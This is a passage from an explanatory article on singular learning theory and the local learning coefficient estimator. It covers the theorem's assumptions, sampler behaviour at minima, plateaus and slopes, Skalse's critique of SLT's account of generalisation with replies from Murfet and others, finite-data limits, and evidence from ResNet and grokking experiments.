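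The theorem compares the estimates that the two losses would give at the same checkpoint. Throughout the region the sampler visits, it assumes that the gradients of the two losses differ by less than A and the losses themselves by less than B. It also assumes that the loss changes by at most Q per unit of distance and its gradient by at most M, and that nβM lies between γ − 2/ε and γ. Given enough data and a constant step size, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by less than about

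nβ·Q·A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B.

If the bound is small, the estimator can't distinguish the true distribution from the effective one. Raising β increases the bound unless A and B shrink, so fewer modes can be left out. This is the basis for treating temperature as a resolution.

The condition nβM < γ is demanding because M is at least as large as the steepest curvature, so the localization pull must be stronger than the curvature of the loss in every direction. In a quadratic valley, each direction would then add less than 1/4 to λ̂, when it should add 1/2. For the settings used on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model (nβ = 10 and γ = 300), the condition requires M < 30. The paper found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but cites a largest curvature of about 150 in a small trained ResNet. It also says the proof may need large minibatches, which SGLD doesn't use in practice.

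The theorem does not treat early checkpoints separately, and its assumptions rule out a useful bound for many of them. If a checkpoint is at a critical point of the effective loss, the whole gradient of the true loss comes from the omitted modes, so A must be larger than ‖g‖. While a network is rapidly learning a pattern, its gradient towards that pattern is large, and the bound becomes too loose to be useful. The argument is better suited to a network that has finished learning one set of patterns and has hardly begun on the next. Even there, the theorem shows only that two estimates are close, not that either equals a learning coefficient. The paper states that it does not completely resolve the puzzle.

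### Minima, plateaus and slopes

If a checkpoint is near a local minimum and the sampler settles around that minimum, the estimate is too low by nβδ, where δ is how far the checkpoint's loss is above the loss at the minimum. For δ = 0.01, this error is 0.3 at nβ = 30 and about 55 at nβ = 5,450, the value used in the original MNIST experiment, where the estimates were around 1,000. The accurate results for trained deep linear networks show that the error can be negligible in practice. Estimates near a minimum can therefore be trusted nearly as much as those at an exact minimum, though they still depend on the sampler's settings.

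Chen and colleagues found that long plateaus dominated their training runs, at losses matching those of known critical points, so the loss has almost no slope at many checkpoints in such a run. If the loss is exactly constant around a checkpoint, the checkpoint is a local minimum with λ = 0. At a saddle, however, the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction. With nβ = 30, a direction of curvature −0.1 adds −0.21 to the estimate at γ = 10 and −0.75 at γ = 5. At γ = 3 or below, the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak to hold the sampler, which moves away until the shape of the loss further out stops it. Comparing λ̂ between two plateaus is reasonable if the chains rarely drop below their starting loss and the same plateau has the higher λ̂ at several values of γ.

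When the network is on a slope, λ̂ should not be read as a learning coefficient, even if it is positive. This applies to checkpoints taken early in training or during a sudden drop in the loss. The values of λ̂ on the plateaus before and after a drop are better evidence of a change in complexity than its path in between. Researchers can check how much the slope matters by computing the gradient g on the full dataset and comparing (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ with λ̂. In the quadratic approximation, the slope can lower the estimate by at most this amount, provided no direction curves downwards. If the amount is a small fraction of λ̂, the slope has little effect on the estimate.

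## Whether the theory behind the coefficient explains deep learning

Even a perfect estimate of λ might not explain why trained networks generalise to data they have not seen. Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that it does not. Skalse's example is a network with 500,000 parameters that is trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits and classifies new digits well. The same network could usually also fit the training images and wrongly labelled test images at the same time, so many of the functions it can express fit the training data but fail elsewhere. The puzzle is why training seldom finds these functions.

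Singular learning theory seems to explain why deep learning generalises. With enough data, a Bayesian learner concentrates on parameters with low λ. These parameters have few effective dimensions, which suggests that they compute simple functions, and simple functions tend to generalise.

### Skalse's argument

Skalse rejects the inference from low λ to simple functions. When many functions fit the data, a learner chooses among them according to its inductive bias, the preference it had before seeing any data. In a Bayesian learner, this preference comes from the prior over parameters and the parameter–function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. SLT's theorems hold for almost any prior and a very wide class of maps, good and bad, so Skalse concludes that the theorems can't explain why neural networks in particular generalise.

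Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ is calculated from the parameter–function map, so the theory takes the map into account. Forré also pointed to Watanabe's λ/n term for the error of a Bayesian learner, which is a result about generalisation. These objections correct Skalse's wording, but most of the argument still holds, because the theorems don't identify which maps give a low λ on real data, even though λ depends on the map. Lau and colleagues note that the prior drops out of the leading terms as long as it is positive at w\*.

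Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1). The constant 1 is intuitively the simplest. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, and that this biases the learner towards the more complicated function.

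The claim about λ is wrong for this polynomial, though the bias is real. When the inputs are spread over an interval, a low loss requires all five coefficients to be nearly right. Each coefficient is a product of separate parameters, and its squared error adds exactly 1/2 to λ, whether the coefficient should equal 0 or 1. So λ is 5/2 for all five functions. They differ only in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so x⁴ has more volume by a factor that grows as a power of a logarithm. If the loss measured only the fit at x = 1, λ would be 1/2 at every solution.

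The example works with a small change. If the coefficients are a, b², c³, d⁴ and e⁵, with one parameter each, λ is about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the estimator, was unsure which solution had the lower λ in an earlier version of Skalse's example, but agreed that some model of this kind would support Skalse's point.

### Murfet's reply and the concessions

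Murfet separated two questions about generalisation. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, when older criteria penalise every parameter. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, generalise on the data people care about. Murfet thought SLT was close to answering the first question but far from answering the second.

The MNIST network in the original paper has 1.9 million parameters and an estimated coefficient of around 1,000. With 60,000 examples, the classical penalty d/2n is about 16 per example, far more than the loss of 2.3 from guessing at random among ten digits. Replacing d/2 with 1,000 reduces the penalty to 0.017. This calculation treats λ̂ as λ and the network as a Bayesian learner, but it shows how a network with so many parameters can still predict well.

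For the second part, Murfet used Watanabe's formula for the average loss of parameters drawn from the posterior,

G(n) ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another coefficient from the theory. The formula turns the puzzle into the question of why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data. Murfet said that this was an important open question and that the reduction was still progress. Lau's estimator measures only λ, so even an accurate estimate supplies just one of the three quantities.

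Skalse agreed that the reduction was relevant and non-trivial, and said Murfet's second question was exactly the intended criticism. Skalse also accepted Watanabe's theorems as true and non-trivial, called the polynomial artificial and cherry-picked, and expected SLT to help with sudden changes during training.

Murfet conceded that Skalse's criticism of SLT's messaging was fair. Some introductory posts had used "generalisation" so broadly that readers could think SLT had solved the second part, and Murfet had met people at a meeting in Berkeley who believed this. Murfet saw SLT's current value in the study of phase transitions and emergent structure. Liam Carroll, who wrote one of the posts, "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor", defended its title as suitably ambiguous at a time when almost nobody had heard of the theory.

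### Simple for the model and simple in itself

The reply that carries Lau's own name is an appendix to the conference paper, written partly in response to Skalse. There, Lau and colleagues distinguish complexity for a particular model from complexity that doesn't depend on any model. An example of the second kind is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a function. They state that λ is, on its face, a measure of the first kind, and they give their own example of the two coming apart:

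f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1.

Here f₁ is simple, such as the identity function, and f₂ is complicated, such as a random lookup table. If f₂ is the true function, the model's error is w⁸(f₁ − f₂), so the squared loss grows as w¹⁶. The loss stays below ε for w up to about ε^(1/16), which gives λ = 1/16. If f₁ is the true function, the best setting is w = 1. The error is proportional to 1 − w⁸, which is about 8(1 − w) near w = 1, so the squared loss is quadratic there and λ = 1/2.

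If the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1, 56% of the possible values of w give a function within a squared error of 0.0001 of the lookup table, while only 0.13% give one that close to the identity.

Lau and colleagues concede that a bias towards low λ can't by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions. A Bayesian learner prefers whatever has low λ in its own model, so the explanation would be circular, as Skalse had said. They hope that real networks differ from the example. A network's parameters define an algorithm, so they are more like "source code" than "tuning constants", and λ might then follow a notion of simplicity that many architectures share. They leave this to future work.

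Deep linear networks give the hope some support. For a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 50 when the true function is a full-rank matrix and 37.5 when it is zero, so the simpler function has the lower λ. A commenter under Skalse's post described a similar effect in ReLU networks with one input, which compute functions made of straight pieces joined at kinks. When two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and the parameters that set its position can vary without changing the function. Functions with fewer visible kinks therefore leave more directions in parameter space free.

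Skalse replied that this is probably true of neural networks but depends on how the model is parameterised, and agreed that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in networks. However, Skalse argued that assuming this correlation makes SLT unnecessary. Skalse instead proposed that simple functions occupy exponentially more of a network's parameter space, and that training resembles drawing at random from the parameters that fit the data. Another commenter answered that any parameter–function map with a simple description, even one that generalises badly, assigns little volume to very complex functions. Skalse's explanation therefore isn't specific to neural networks either.

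Skalse had called SLT's generalisation bound a sleight of hand because it guarantees good results only relative to the learner's own prior. Dmitry Vaintrob, who had studied the learning coefficient of modular addition, agreed that this is what the theory proves but thought the result substantial. He compared it to the fact that light follows a locally fastest path, which is worth knowing even if that path isn't the simplest one. Vaintrob, Forré and Carroll did not write the paper on the coefficient, so their defences should not be attributed to Lau.

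### Finite data

SLT's formulas keep the terms that dominate as the number of training examples, n, grows. Networks often have more parameters than training examples, and the omitted terms can then be larger than those kept. This can happen even with plenty of data. For example, suppose a model with 1,000 parameters has two minima with equal loss. Minimum A has 1,000 directions of curvature 0.001, so λ = 500. Minimum B has 600 directions of curvature 1 and 400 flat ones, so λ = 300.

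With a Gaussian prior of variance 1 around each minimum, a direction of curvature a adds exactly ½ log(1 + na) to the free energy. At n = 10,000 these terms sum to about 1,200 for A and 2,760 for B, so almost all of the posterior weight is at A, which has the higher λ. B has more posterior weight than A only above about 32 million examples.

Vaintrob's later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, raises this problem, warning that in high dimensions the errors at finite n can be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. In the example, the ratio of posterior weights is about e^1560 in the wrong direction. The post also points out that the exact result requires an exact singularity, so it doesn't give the nearly quartic loss 0.01w² + w⁴ the λ of a purely quartic loss.

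For a learner with finite data, λ̂ can be more informative than λ. If one ignores the randomness of the sample, the rate at which the free energy grows with log n is exactly n times the average excess loss. Lau's estimator computes the same quantity when nβ equals n. For the nearly quartic loss, the estimate of 0.37 at nβ = 10,000 is therefore the complexity penalty for a learner with 10,000 examples. But the usual choices of nβ are far smaller than n, so the resulting estimates apply to a learner with much less data.

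Murfet treated the accuracy of the formulas at finite n as an empirical question. The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in the toy model of superposition, but it was still an open question whether it would remain useful for large language models. Murfet said that SLT is "not yet a theory of deep learning", and gave the infinite-data limit as one of the main reasons.

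Skalse also has a different objection to the limit, which is that generalisation needs no special explanation when data is unlimited. Classical theory already guarantees that a learner with a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many different labellings it can fit) approaches the best function it can express as the data grows, if it minimises the training error. When a commenter objected that the classical bounds are far too loose for real networks, Skalse limited the claim to cases with enough data to overcome the inductive bias. Watanabe's λ/n is still more informative than such a guarantee, because it gives the average rate at which the error falls.

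Skalse also doubts that the most singular points will dominate the posterior in practice. The theorem requires an analytic loss (one equal to its power series near every point), and ReLU networks don't have one. Skalse's example is min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along both axes. On the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, about 10% of the area with loss below a small tolerance has both coordinates within 0.1 of zero, and this share stays at 10% as the tolerance shrinks. For the analytic loss x²y², the share rises towards 100%, but very slowly, from 55% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ to 76% at 10⁻¹⁶.

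### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe a learner that samples from the posterior, but people train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows a single path through parameter space. Carroll regards it as settled that singularities govern the generalisation error of Bayesian learners, which Watanabe proved, but calls the relation to SGD an open question. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ also matters for the biases of SGD, but they write that nobody knows whether its connection with generalisation holds outside the Bayesian setting.

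Skalse, the critic, worries less than the defenders do about the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. Skalse thinks the two are empirically close, while Murfet saw a larger difference. Vaintrob thought that many people underestimate the difference, and cited networks that memorise modular addition even though they could learn a solution that generalises. Skalse replied that a Bayesian learner would also memorise sometimes, since memorising solutions have some posterior weight, and asked whether networks do so more often than the theory predicts. A direct test would be to count how often training reaches each solution and compare the counts with the posterior weights.

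### Relatively finite variance

The condition of relatively finite variance requires all the best parameters to give the same probability distribution. It also requires an inequality. Let r be the log of the probability that a best parameter assigns to an example divided by the probability that another parameter w assigns to it. The average of r must be at least some positive constant times the average of r². So a parameter can't change the predictions for individual examples a lot while hardly changing the average loss.

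The first part matters, for example, when the data are flips of a fair coin and the model only allows heads probabilities of at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The settings 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good on average. But after 10,000 flips their total losses typically differ by about 40 by chance, while a λ of 1/2 contributes only 4.6 to the free energy. A local coefficient avoids this case because a small enough region contains only one of the two solutions.

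The second part can fail even in a tiny region. Suppose that moving the parameters by w changes the loss on each example in proportion to w, while the average loss rises only as w⁴. Random differences between examples then shift the free energy by an amount that grows as n^(1/3), where n is the number of examples, and this eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. With 60,000 examples, n^(1/3) is about 39 and log n is about 11.

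Both parts of the condition hold automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, as in the tests on deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues are unsure whether the condition holds for real data. They add that SLT's assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for many of its results, and that most can be relaxed case by case. Nobody has done this for the networks to which researchers usually apply the estimator, so accurate estimates on deep linear networks don't show whether the theory applies to those networks.

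### Evidence from trained networks

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and varied one training setting at a time, with five random seeds for each value. Higher learning rates (from 0.005 to 0.2), smaller batches (from 1,024 down to 16) and higher momentum (from 0 to 0.9) all gave lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached a training loss of about zero, so the difference couldn't have been seen in the training loss. Penalising large weights also lowered λ̂.

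We would expect this if low λ helped networks generalise, but it has other possible explanations. Plain gradient descent can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, so raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.2 lowers that limit from 400 to 10. Lower curvature can reduce λ̂ without changing λ. With the sampler settings of these experiments, a direction of curvature 1 would contribute about 0.46 to the estimate and one of curvature 0.1 about 0.12. Raising the learning rate may also improve accuracy and lower λ̂ through separate mechanisms. A better test would vary only the random seed and check whether runs with lower λ̂ have higher accuracy.

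Cullen and colleagues compared solutions within the same training run by studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later. In 100 runs on addition modulo 53, λ̂ rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on unseen sums climbed sharply. Training accuracy hardly changed during the fall, and the estimates used only training data. This fits the idea that the network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one that fits equally well. But SLT doesn't predict the timing, because its theorems describe what happens as data are added, and the dataset here was fixed.

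Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. It rose and fell with λ̂ until the end of the grokking phase, so up to that point λ̂ added little information beyond ordinary curvature. Afterwards the trace rose again while λ̂ kept falling to a plateau. They interpret this as the network using fewer directions, with steeper curvature in those that remain. Accuracy had levelled off by then, so this difference can't explain why the network generalised.

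In further runs, higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak of λ̂. Cullen and colleagues describe the link between these results and SLT as an interpretation, not a derivation.

Their exact formulas do not predict the fall in λ̂ either. For a modulus p and a hidden layer of width K, they give at most pK/2 for a memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalising one. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, so the generalising solution has the higher value. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula freezes the first layer and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than its width, which would lower the generalising value. The network would have to use fewer than about 344 of its 1,024 neurons for that value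 to fall below the memorising bound.
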